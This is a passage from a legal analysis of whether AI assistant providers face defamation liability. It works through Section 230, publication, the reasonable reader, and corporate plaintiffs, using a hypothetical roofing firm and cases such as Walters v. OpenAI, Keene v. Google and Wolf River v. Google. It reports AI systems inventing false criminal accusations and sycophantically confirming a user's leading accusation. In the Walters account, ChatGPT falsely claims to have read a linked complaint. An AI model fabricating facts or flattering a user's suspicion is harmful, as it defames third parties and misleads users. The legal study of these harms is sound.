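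Halden would answer that it is suing over the assistant's own remark, and that Jones chose not to sue over Richie's. A comparable remark by Richie would have been "I checked this, and it's true," written under the post about the classroom.

 

That sentence would have been a factual claim by Richie, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Section 230 would have covered it. Answering "yes" to a direct question makes much the same claim.

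The audience differs as well. The posts about Jones reached the public and would have harmed her even if Richie had written nothing. In a private chat, the accusing user is the only reader and already knows the accusation, so only the reply can turn a suspicion into a belief. The Sixth Circuit also noted that Jones had not tried to identify or sue the anonymous authors. Halden has no other author to sue for the confirmation, a problem that also concerned the Munich court.

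The part of *Jones* about the operator's own remarks therefore seems to fit an assistant that says "yes" better than the part about adoption does. The strongest counterargument is that the judges wanted to spare courts from deciding when an operator has adopted someone's statement, and a suit over a one-word reply would make courts decide that again.

### The Halden Roofing replies under Section 230

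If the user asked the leading question, the four replies would probably fare as follows.

| Reply | Source of the damaging content | Would Section 230 protect the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The user | Probably |
| Endorses | The user for the accusation, the assistant for the confirmation | Probably not, but this is the closest case |
| Elaborates | The assistant, for the eleven homeowners and the investigation | Almost certainly not for those details |
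| Corrects | None | The provider doesn't need it |

Section 230 treats the attributing reply very differently from the republication rule, under which attribution is no defence. Under Section 230, the accusation is the user's content, which the assistant passed back. The advice to keep the receipt is the provider's own content, like Richie's comment, but it doesn't defame anyone. The same reasoning would probably protect an assistant that accurately quotes a customer's online review and links to it.

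The user's wording affects the provider's protection more when the assistant endorses the accusation than when it gives one of the other replies. If the user writes "Halden Roofing takes people's deposits and vanishes. Tell me I'm right" and the assistant agrees, it adds less than it would by answering a question, and a judge who takes the instruction about close cases seriously might protect the provider. If the user had only asked "Is Halden Roofing reliable?", the provider could not attribute any of the accusation to the user.

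The damning review is a harder case. If the assistant only polishes the user's account, the provider can argue that it improved the writing and did not change the false part. Halden could reply that the assistant created the sentences. A date or deposit amount that the assistant invented would considerably weaken the provider's position, at least if it made the accusation more damaging or more believable.

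### The dispute over immunity

Volokh is the best-known opponent of immunity for AI companies. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), he and the law professor Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. He argues from the wording of the law that Congress protected companies from liability for what others say, which does not include a false accusation that a model composes.

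The law's two authors think Section 230 would not protect an AI company. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, holds this view, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, took the same position in 2023. Their opinions are some evidence of what Congress intended, but courts interpret the text that Congress passed, and neither author was thinking about language models in 1996. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have accepted this view. At a Senate hearing quoted by Marcus in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, a senator reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI.

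Jess Miers, a law professor and the leading advocate on the other side, has argued since 2023 that an assistant produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its output resembles the search snippets and autocomplete suggestions that Section 230 already protects. This argument is most persuasive when the user works hard to get the libel. Miers told Reason that it is difficult to defend holding a company liable when a user has deliberately bypassed its reasonable safeguards.

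That argument would help a provider whose assistant twice refused to call Halden a fraud and complied only after the user disguised the request as fiction. It helps much less when the assistant agrees at the first suggestion, because the user did not have to get around any safeguards. It is also partly an argument about fault, so a provider with good safeguards might defeat a negligence claim without any immunity.

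Supporters of immunity worry that a provider facing lawsuits would stop its assistant from discussing complaints about any company, including true ones. The Sixth Circuit had the same worry about consumer websites. Opponents reply that Section 230 always left the original speaker answerable, whereas immunity for a hallucination would leave nobody answerable. That reply is convincing when the assistant invents details, but less so when it only answers "yes", because the user did make the accusation and may repeat it to others.

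Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor who generally defends Section 230, has suggested a middle position. Reason reports that he thinks the law might treat the model and the prompting user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. The statute's words "in whole or in part" allow for this. But under the existing text, each co-creator would lose Section 230's protection rather than have liability shared or reduced.

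### What courts had decided by late 2026

In the closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over Facebook advertisements that had lured people into a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. A federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the advertisements' wording, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved similar advertisements, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms had spread them, and the court accepted the defence.

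*Bouck* resembles the Halden problem because a third party supplied the starting material and an AI tool allegedly helped write the result, but it is a weak precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that other courts don't have to follow its ruling. The court later dismissed the case on an unrelated ground, federal securities law.

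The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts *Bouck* and an earlier case against Meta, *Forrest*, with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal district court held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. Together these decisions suggest that courts are generally willing to protect a company that uses AI to sort, promote or remove what people have written, but are more doubtful when the AI helps to write it.

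Lawsuits about chatbots have mostly not addressed Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that the parties in the first wave of cases argued over theories that do not depend on it. That wave includes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. A commentator interviewed by Fortune (2025) said the company had not claimed Section 230 as a defence, and took this as a sign that such companies doubt it would work.

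The issue may come up in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's product communicates directly with users rather than passively storing other people's information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

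Google did not rely on Section 230 in its *Starbuck* motion either. The three arguments Adams considered were about damages, publication and actual malice.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests a reason for this restraint. AI companies want courts to treat their output as protected speech under the First Amendment and the companies themselves as interactive computer services. A company that tests this in court risks a ruling that AI output isn't speech at all, and it could then lose both protections. Another, simpler reason is probably that a company that expects to lose on Section 230 is better off winning on another ground and leaving the question open for itself and its competitors.

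Courts have been narrowing Section 230 in cases that don't involve AI assistants. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against Meta in a case about Instagram. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) describes the ruling as severely limiting, or perhaps eliminating, Section 230 in that state. This could matter for defamation, since state courts hear many defamation suits.

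In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible. The Sixth Circuit took that view in *Jones*, describing the protection as "effectively lost" if a case wrongly goes to trial. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a provider that loses an early motion may have to go through evidence-gathering and a trial before an appeals court considers its Section 230 argument. This makes an already uncertain defence considerably less useful for avoiding legal costs.

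### Users who repost the reply

Section 230 protects a "user" as well as a provider. The California Supreme Court relied on that word in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) to protect a woman who had posted someone else's article to internet newsgroups. Techdirt (2014) read *Jones* as confirming that people who retweet a defamatory post are safe in the United States, and New Hampshire's highest court reached that result in *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022). In *Chabot v. Frazier* (2025), a Texas case, a defendant invoked Section 230 over republished news articles. The court, quoted in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), summarized the law as generally barring libel claims against someone who "merely passively permits" the republishing of another's content.

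Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant whether Halden is reliable, gets the story about eleven lost deposits, and posts a screenshot. The homeowner did not create the story, so if the assistant's provider is an information content provider, the story came from "another" such provider and the homeowner has a good claim to Section 230 protection. A stranger who shares the screenshot has an even stronger claim.

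A user who wrote the accusation is in a much weaker position, because that user supplied part of what makes the post defamatory and Section 230 does not protect people who repeat their own statements. The user might keep the protection for the invented investigation but not for the claim that Halden takes deposits and vanishes. Section 230 also doesn't cover a caption the user writes, such as "I looked into this firm and it's a scam."

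A user who reposts an assistant's reply from a private chat may also have difficulty claiming Section 230 protection. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that an editor who publishes material without believing that the sender meant it for posting online makes the decision to publish, and so loses the protection. An assistant's reply in a private chat is not obviously meant for posting, though the user could answer that providers know people share these replies and often provide a share button. Someone who reposts a reply that Grok has already published on X would not have this problem.

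The protection also covers only online services and their users, so a newspaper that printed the reply on paper would have to defend itself under ordinary defamation law.

### Proposals to change the law

Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have settled the question by excluding generative AI from the protection, according to Fortune. It did not become law. If courts already agree with Volokh and Cox, such a bill would change few outcomes, though accused parties would no longer have to argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

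Other proposals go much further. In December 2025, senators led by Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal all of Section 230 two years after the bill passes. An undated draft from Senator Warner's office would instead replace the word "information" with "speech" in the definition of an information content provider. That change would raise the new question of whether a model's output is speech, but it would keep the words "in whole or in part."

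Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, write that if Section 230 were repealed, the First Amendment might still bar some claims over hosting other people's speech, though probably fewer than Section 230 does now. Repeal might matter less to providers of AI assistants than to their users. Section 230 probably doesn't protect a provider whose assistant invents an investigation into Halden, but repeal would again subject the stranger who shares the screenshot to the republication rule.

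## Whether a reply seen only by the accuser can defame

Most replies that endorse an accusation never reach the public. Suppose a user types that Halden Roofing takes deposits and vanishes, and the assistant answers "Yes, they do". The only reader already thought so, and the reply may not have lowered anyone's opinion of Halden. That doesn't by itself settle a defamation claim under American law, which separates three questions: whether anyone other than Halden received the statement, whether a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and whether this reader believed it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the best-known American ruling on an assistant's reply, a Georgia judge largely merged the second and third questions, and the accused man lost.

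### One reader is enough

Publication requires communication to only one person, and that person can be the accuser. Section 577 of the Restatement covers both intentional and negligent communication, and it makes no exception for a recipient who already believed the accusation. So publication is complete once the user reads the assistant's reply.

OpenAI (2023) at first argued, in its motion to dismiss Walters's suit, that there had been no publication and that no listener had believed the accusation. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, from January 2024, rejected the motion without giving reasons. When OpenAI later asked for judgment, it focused on other arguments.

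A small audience can help the accused party. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court let the contractor keep its damages without proving actual malice, partly because a confidential report to so few people was not a matter of public concern. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, pointed out that ChatGPT had made the accusation to only one person, but the Georgia court thought his case did involve a matter of public concern. Halden, a small firm whose customers ask about it in private, looks more like the contractor.

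### Reading a statement as fact

A false statement defames someone only if a reasonable reader would take it as stating facts about them. The American Enterprise Institute illustrates this with a parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine, which suggested that the preacher Jerry Falwell had had sex with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell lost his libel claim because the jury concluded that no reasonable reader would take the parody as fact.

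The test depends on the words in context, so a label doesn't decide the outcome. Walters cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia decision, for the rule that calling a book a novel doesn't protect its author if readers could reasonably understand the damaging parts as facts about a real person.

Courts disagree about whether a statement can be defamatory if its reader didn't believe it. Under the traditional American view it can, and disbelief only reduces the damages. But OpenAI cited decisions from Georgia and elsewhere under which a statement that no recipient believed is not defamatory. This rarely matters in a suit over a newspaper article, since some readers will have believed it. A private chat has only one reader, so the claim may depend on whether that person believed the statement.

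### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, his friend of more than ten years, edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and in 2023 sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State over how his office had investigated it. Riehl received a press release linking to the complaint and asked ChatGPT for a summary.

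OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from the logs. Riehl first pasted in passages from the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and proceeded as follows:

1. He pasted the complaint's web address and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
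2. He pasted the address again without any other text. ChatGPT now answered that it had reviewed the document, and described a suit against an unnamed treasurer of the foundation for embezzlement.
3. He asked whether it could read the address. ChatGPT answered yes and identified the defendant as Mark Walters.
4. He asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT wrote one, which made Walters the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post.

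Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who was supposedly suing Walters. Gottlieb told him none of it had happened. Riehl never published the story, and when he and Walters typed the same prompts the next day, neither could reproduce the accusation.

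Riehl had seen several warnings about inaccurate output. OpenAI displayed one when people signed up or logged in, and another under the text box throughout the chat. Its terms of use, which he accepted in January 2023 and again on the day of the conversation, also stated that output might not accurately reflect real people or facts. He had previously received answers he called "flat-out fictional."

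The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he immediately "knew something was off" and that he knew Walters had no role in the foundation's finances. Walters quoted other parts of the testimony, in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had consulted his business partner, who thought the accusation could be true.

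These accounts conflict less than either side suggested. Riehl knew immediately that ChatGPT was not describing the complaint he had sent, but for a while he suspected that it had found a different, real lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote but argued that no reasonable user would have read the reply that way.

### Three grounds for judgment

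On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. A court may decide a case this way, without a trial, only if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling, sets out three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The judge held that the reply had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that it stated actual facts. She relied on the disclaimers, on ChatGPT's replies about its lack of internet access and its knowledge cutoff, and on Riehl's admission that he knew after some research that the output was false.

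She also found no evidence of fault. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had not rebutted an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters needed to prove actual malice, but he had not proved even negligence.

The remaining ground was damages. American law often presumes harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but the judge held that Walters had rebutted the presumption by testifying that the reply did not harm him. Walters could not get punitive damages either, because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires, and had not proved actual malice.

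In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman calls the suit so weak that it offers only a little guidance for later ones. The lack of damages alone would have ended it. But other providers will want to rely on the court's ruling about meaning, which has problems.

The judge's reasonable reader knew nearly everything Riehl knew. Riehl had the real complaint, sat on the foundation's board and was a friend of the accused man. A court that gives the reasonable reader all of this knowledge comes close to asking whether Riehl himself believed the reply.

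The judge also reasoned, in a passage that Goldman quotes, that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But people verify a statement because they take it as a claim of fact that might be true, and nobody would have tried to verify the Falwell parody. It also seems that a jury should resolve any dispute over the testimony about Riehl's suspicions, although this would not have saved Walters's claim, which also failed on the other two grounds.

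The ruling is a poor fit for a user who accuses Halden. Riehl accused nobody. He asked for a summary of a document, and almost everything he knew contradicted the reply. The accuser already suspects what he or she is asking about, so "yes" seems the most plausible answer. A provider could still rely on the general disclaimers, but it could not argue that the reader disbelieved the reply.

### *Keene v. Google*

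Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from the decision in James Keene's suit over four of Google's AI Overviews. According to Keene, they appeared in May and June 2025 in response to two searches, neither of which accused him of anything. Keene had pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In prison he worked as an FBI informant, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer, and his conviction was later expunged.

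| Search | What the overview stated about Keene | Did the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving life without parole for multiple convictions | Yes |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving life without parole for murdering three women | Yes |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Convicted of drug trafficking | No |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |

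The drug-trafficking claim probably failed because it was too close to the truth, given Keene's guilty plea. His amended complaint, filed in October 2026, omits that claim and describes the matching exhibit as dismissed on Google's motion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). It adds overviews from 2026, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and names people who allegedly saw the same or similar results.

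Google argued that every AI Overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes". The complaint did not mention a notice, and Keene maintained that his lawyer's test searches had produced overviews without one. Judge Thomas Durkin therefore did not take the notice into account and left the factual dispute over whether it appeared for later.

Google also argued that users could easily have checked the linked Wikipedia article, which did not contain the false statements. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would see no reason to check, and that a citation makes an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts. The Munich court had rejected much the same argument in May.

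Google also relied on *Walters*, but Durkin found the context entirely different. Riehl had deliberately asked a language model to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that it was unreliable. Someone who searches for Keene's net worth wants factual information, and Google says the purpose of search is to connect users with "relevant and reliable information".

Durkin therefore asked how an ordinary searcher would understand the overviews. Keene alleged that family, friends and acquaintances had seen two of the overviews, and some of them presumably knew that he was not in prison. If a court had to take the particular reader's position, as the Georgia judge did, that knowledge might have hurt Keene's claim.

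The difference between a chatbot and a search engine is less clear than it was in 2023. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not search the web, and two of the signs Judge Cason relied on came from that limit. An assistant that searches the web and adds links to its answer about Halden is more like Google's overview, even if the user reads the answer in a chat window. Durkin's reasoning about citations would apply to it with little change.

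### How much a disclaimer can do

Neither ruling establishes that a general disclaimer alone defeats a claim. In *Walters*, the disclaimer was one of several warnings to an experienced user, and in *Keene*, the judge has not yet decided whether users saw one. Goldman observes that if general disclaimers were enough, there would be nothing left to litigate, since any provider can display one.

OpenAI had some authority for giving weight to its warnings. It cited decisions in which courts found no defamatory meaning because the defendant had used cautious language such as "could" and "we do not know". Walters replied that the speakers in those cases had given opinions or predictions, while ChatGPT stated the embezzlement as fact and the warning appeared elsewhere on the screen. Walters's reading seems the better one for most of those cases, though in one New York case the defendant had also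 disclaimed the accuracy of its information. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true, which is no protection under the republication rule.

As with the Munich overviews, a warning about the particular accusation would probably do more than a general notice, which covers everything the assistant says, including Halden's phone number. A specific assurance of accuracy may also outweigh a general warning. MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reports that, in a suit over the Netflix series *Baby Reindeer*, the court gave more weight to an opening card that called the story true than to a disclaimer at the end of each episode. By the same reasoning, an assistant that answers "Yes, I checked" would undo much of the effect of a general notice below its reply.

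One policy argument for rewarding disclaimers, made by AEI, is that the *Walters* outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults. But the companies also advertise these products as useful sources of information, and people increasingly use them that way. Users can also easily ignore a warning that almost never proves relevant. An article on Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that the Georgia court's assumption about what users believe will become harder to sustain as assistants become more accurate and more trusted.

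### When the accused party types the prompt

If Halden's owner asks an assistant about her own firm and only she reads the answer, there is no publication, because no third party has received it. The case is harder if a lawyer, employee or friend asks on her behalf, because that person is a third party but Halden arranged for the statement to reach them.

Section 583 of the Restatement makes consent a complete defence. The accused party need not know that the statement will be defamatory, only its exact words or that there is reason to think it may be defamatory. The standard example is a dismissed schoolteacher who demands that the school board publish its reasons. If the board does so and the reasons are defamatory, the teacher has consented to the publication. Courts often call this invited defamation.

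Section 584 adds an exception for an honest inquiry. Someone who hears of a libel against them may try to find out whether it exists, what it says and where it came from, and if the defamer repeats it in response, the inquiry is no defence. This seems to protect Halden's lawyer, who types a customer's prompt to see whether the assistant still gives the same answer, but not obviously a lawyer who tries fifty increasingly suggestive prompts until one produces a libel. Some American courts do not follow the exception and refuse to count a statement that the plaintiff's own agent drew out.

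English law once favoured the accused party much more. In *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer* (1849), the Duke sent a servant to buy a seventeen-year-old newspaper containing a libel against him, and the court treated the sale as a new publication. Modern English courts would probably stop such a claim. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), only five people in England had opened the disputed material, three of them connected with the claimant, and the Court of Appeal ended the case because so little was at stake.

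Google made an argument of this kind in *Starbuck*, telling the Delaware court that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was actually misled, according to Brittain (2025) at Reuters. Starbuck's lawyer called this "victim blaming". Adams refused to dismiss any part of the suit at that early stage. Soon after Starbuck sued, Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that he thought the claims could succeed where they involved people whom the statements might have deceived, as opposed to people who already knew about the hallucinations and were investigating them.

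A provider can't use the accuser's invitation in the same way. Only Halden can consent to damage to its own reputation, so a user who writes "Tell me I'm right" invites the defamation but can't consent to it for Halden. OpenAI accused Riehl of intentionally misusing ChatGPT, but even if he had, that would not have meant Walters consented. The user's wording may still affect whether the provider was at fault.

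Test prompts can be useful evidence even when they don't count as publications. Keene's lawyer used them to dispute the disclaimer, and an accused party could use them to show that an assistant kept repeating an accusation after a complaint.

### Whether confirming a belief does new harm

A provider could accept that the accuser is a third party who took "yes" as fact, and still argue that the reply did not change the accuser's opinion, because the accuser already thought Halden was a fraud.

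This is only convincing if the user was already certain. Suppose a homeowner has read one angry review and puts the chance that Halden cheats its customers at 30 per cent. She expects an assistant to confirm nine in ten true accusations and to confirm one in ten false ones by mistake. After a "yes", she should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79 per cent.

At 30 per cent she might have asked Halden for references. At 79 per cent she will probably hire someone else.

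If the assistant is sycophantic and confirms nine in ten accusations, whether true or false, its "yes" gives her no information, and she should have stayed at 30 per cent. She mistakes the answer for an independent source when it mostly reflects her own question. A general disclaimer would help her little, because she has already allowed for some errors, but not for errors that favour whatever she suggests.

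Riehl's testimony is some evidence that a reply can have this effect. He had known Walters for over ten years and knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, yet he testified that he was "severely doubting what I know about individuals". A stranger to Halden who already suspects the firm has much less reason to doubt a reply that agrees. But ChatGPT had given Riehl a detailed story, including the text of a supposed complaint, so his reaction is better evidence about replies that add details than about a bare "yes".

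The law generally supports Halden here too. Under the Restatement, a statement is defamatory if it tends to harm someone's reputation, regardless of how much it changed one reader's opinion. In *Associated Newspapers v Dingle* (1964), the House of Lords refused to let a newspaper reduce the damages by showing that others had already published similar accusations. The comparison is imperfect because here the earlier accusation came from the reader. A firm seeking compensation for a lost contract would still have to show that the reply, not the earlier suspicion, caused the loss.

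England's requirement of serious harm makes this harder. According to the Inforrm article, a claimant is likely to struggle when the only reader did not believe the statement. A reader who believed the statement would be a better witness, but one lost roofing job is unlikely to be a serious financial loss to Halden unless the job was very large.

### Halden Roofing and its different readers

People in very different positions can ask an assistant the leading question "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" If the assistant answers "Yes, they do", a defamation claim over that answer depends heavily on who asked.

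| Who asks | Publication? | Likely effect of the "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A homeowner who has read one bad review | Yes | Turns a suspicion into a decision to hire someone else |
| A former customer who is certain that Halden cheated him | Yes | Little change in his belief, but a reply he can show to others |
| A reporter who has already confirmed that Halden finished its jobs | Yes | None; this is the reader most like Riehl |
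| Halden's lawyer, checking a customer's report | Doubtful | None, though the log may be useful evidence |
| Halden's owner, alone | No | None on Halden's reputation |

Halden's best case involves the homeowner, because she had no special knowledge that contradicted the reply and she acted on it. The customer who was already certain is closer to the reader the provider describes, whose opinion of Halden could fall no further, at least until he posts a screenshot. Even in his case, a reply that added details would strengthen Halden's claim, because he knew about his own deposit but had never heard of eleven other homeowners or an investigation by the attorney general.

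Halden's greatest difficulty may be finding the homeowner. Walters learned of the accusation because its only reader was his friend. The Munich publishers and Keene sued over search results that other people could see, and Grok's claim about Campact was public. A homeowner who chooses another roofer has no reason to tell Halden why. Even if she told Halden, it would need her screenshot or the provider's log of the conversation to prove what the assistant said.

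## What an accused company must show, and how it differs from a person

A company can sue for defamation in its own name, but only over harm to its business or standing. If an assistant falsely confirms that Halden Roofing takes deposits and vanishes, the firm can claim for lost work but not for distress, because a company has no feelings. Its owner could claim for distress if readers would think the reply was about her too. A company therefore depends more than a person does on evidence of lost money, which is hard to find when the reply appeared in a private chat.

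### Which organizations can sue

Under the Restatement, a for-profit company can sue over a false statement that tends to harm its business or discourage others from dealing with it. A non-profit organization can sue if it relies on financial support from the public and the statement damages its public reputation. Campact, the association that Grok falsely linked to federal funding, would probably meet that test.

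Government bodies can't sue for defamation in the United States. In 1923, Illinois's highest court rejected the city of Chicago's libel suit against the *Chicago Tribune*, which had described the city as broke, because such suits would deter people from criticising the government. The US Supreme Court endorsed that decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, and the House of Lords adopted a similar rule for England in *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993). If an assistant agreed that a town's building department takes bribes, the town would have no claim. An inspector whom readers could identify might have a claim, but would probably need to prove actual malice because inspectors are public officials.

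### When a company is a public figure

Courts disagree about when a company is a public figure. In *Snead v. Redland Aggregates* (1993), a federal appeals court considered how well known the company was to ordinary people in the area, what kind of business it ran, and how much media attention it received. This approach would normally make a national airline a public figure, but not Halden.

Advertising can make a company a public figure. In *Steaks Unlimited v. Deaner* (1980), another appeals court treated a meat seller as a public figure in a dispute about its sales, largely because the seller had advertised intensively.

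In Minnesota, a company that sues a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerned a matter of legitimate public interest in the area where it was published (*Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune*, 1985). A private individual needs to prove only negligence. If a company and its founder sued over the same sentence, the founder would therefore have the easier case.

### Presumed damages and *Greenmoss*

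American courts traditionally presumed that a false accusation of dishonesty in business causes harm, so the plaintiff did not have to prove a particular loss. The Supreme Court restricted this presumption in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A private plaintiff can't recover presumed or punitive damages without proving actual malice, at least where the statement involves a matter of public concern.

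*Greenmoss*, the case about the false bankruptcy report, kept the older rule for private matters. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, employed a 17-year-old student to read bankruptcy filings in Vermont. When a former employee of Greenmoss, the contractor, filed for bankruptcy, the student attributed the filing to the company. The agency sent the report to five subscribers without checking it with Greenmoss.

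Greenmoss's president found out when he discussed financing with his bank. The agency sent the subscribers a correction about a week later but twice refused to tell him who they were. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the award.

Presumed damages would help Halden most after a private reply, because the firm may never learn who read it. But local homeowners have an interest in knowing whether a roofer steals deposits, so a provider could argue that the accusation is a matter of public concern even when only one person reads it.

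Courts don't treat every complaint about a business as a matter of public concern. Star Tribune's *Defamation lawsuit by Twin Cities dentist over negative Google review can proceed* describes a Minnesota dental practice that sued over a patient's Google review. The trial judge held that the posts were not of public concern. That ruling applied a state law for dismissing weak suits over speech early, so it doesn't settle whether the posts are of public concern when deciding damages. A false report that the attorney general has sued a company for consumer fraud seems much more likely to be a matter of public concern.

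### Trade libel

Trade libel, also called injurious falsehood, covers false statements that damage a company's sales without necessarily damaging its reputation. If an assistant agrees that Halden's shingles leak, it criticises the product but may not accuse the firm of anything disgraceful, so Halden would probably have to sue for trade libel. If the assistant agrees that Halden "takes deposits and vanishes", it accuses the firm of dishonesty, and Halden can sue for defamation.

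Trade libel is harder to prove. Courts never presume harm, so the plaintiff must show a specific financial loss. Under the Restatement, even a private company must prove actual malice.

A company usually proves the loss by naming the customers who left. If it can't identify them, the Restatement allows proof that the loss came from a number of unknown people. In practice, this means showing that sales fell and ruling out other explanations. The company can also recover the reasonable cost of countering the statement, for example with advertisements.

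### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

The most detailed American claim for lost business over an AI answer comes from Wolf River Electric, which sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. Lambert reports that the company employs 200 people. According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), served with its complaint, employees noticed around 2 September 2024 that Google was falsely reporting a lawsuit against the company.

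An AI Overview for the search "wolf river electric lawsuit" stated that Wolf River Electric was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. It described misleading claims about savings, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The attorney general had sued other solar companies and several lenders, but never Wolf River.

The overview cited four sources:

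- a *Star Tribune* article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees
- a customer's review on Angie's List
- the attorney general's April 2022 announcement of a suit against ten other parties
- a KROC News report on the same suit

According to Wolf River Electric, none of them reported a suit against the company, and the last two didn't mention the company at all. The *Star Tribune* article may explain some of the confusion, since it covered the attorney general's suit against four lenders and also mentioned a homeowner who had contacted Wolf River. But it appeared in November 2024, so it can't explain what employees saw in September.

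Google's autocomplete also suggested searches that assumed there was a lawsuit. "Lawsuit update today" produced a story about an ongoing 2022 suit, while "sued by attorney general" produced one about a 2024 suit against lenders, supposedly including Wolf River. A search about a settlement produced a story about court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. A customer who clicked on one of these suggestions sent Google a leading prompt, even if they had never heard the accusation.

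Wolf River's complaint lists the following losses, all from March 2025.

| Date | What happened | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A customer cancelled and referred to lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company | $39,680 |
| 4 March | A potential customer refused a proposal after reading online that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 |
| 5 March | A customer cancelled because of Google's accusations, although the chief executive had denied them | $150,000 |
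| 11 March | A non-profit organization cancelled a solar project and a lighting project because of "several lawsuits in the last year" | $174,044 |

These add up to about $390,000. In its complaint, Wolf River seeks more than $50,000 on each defamation claim, which is standard wording in Minnesota and not an estimate. In a letter served with the complaint, it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes these figures from a court decision.

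The listed losses come to less than 2 per cent of $24.7 million, which weakens Wolf River's claim. None of them occurred in 2024. They are also contract prices, and a company can normally recover only the profit it would have made. Wolf River will probably need evidence about many customers it has not yet described, or a convincing analysis of its sales.

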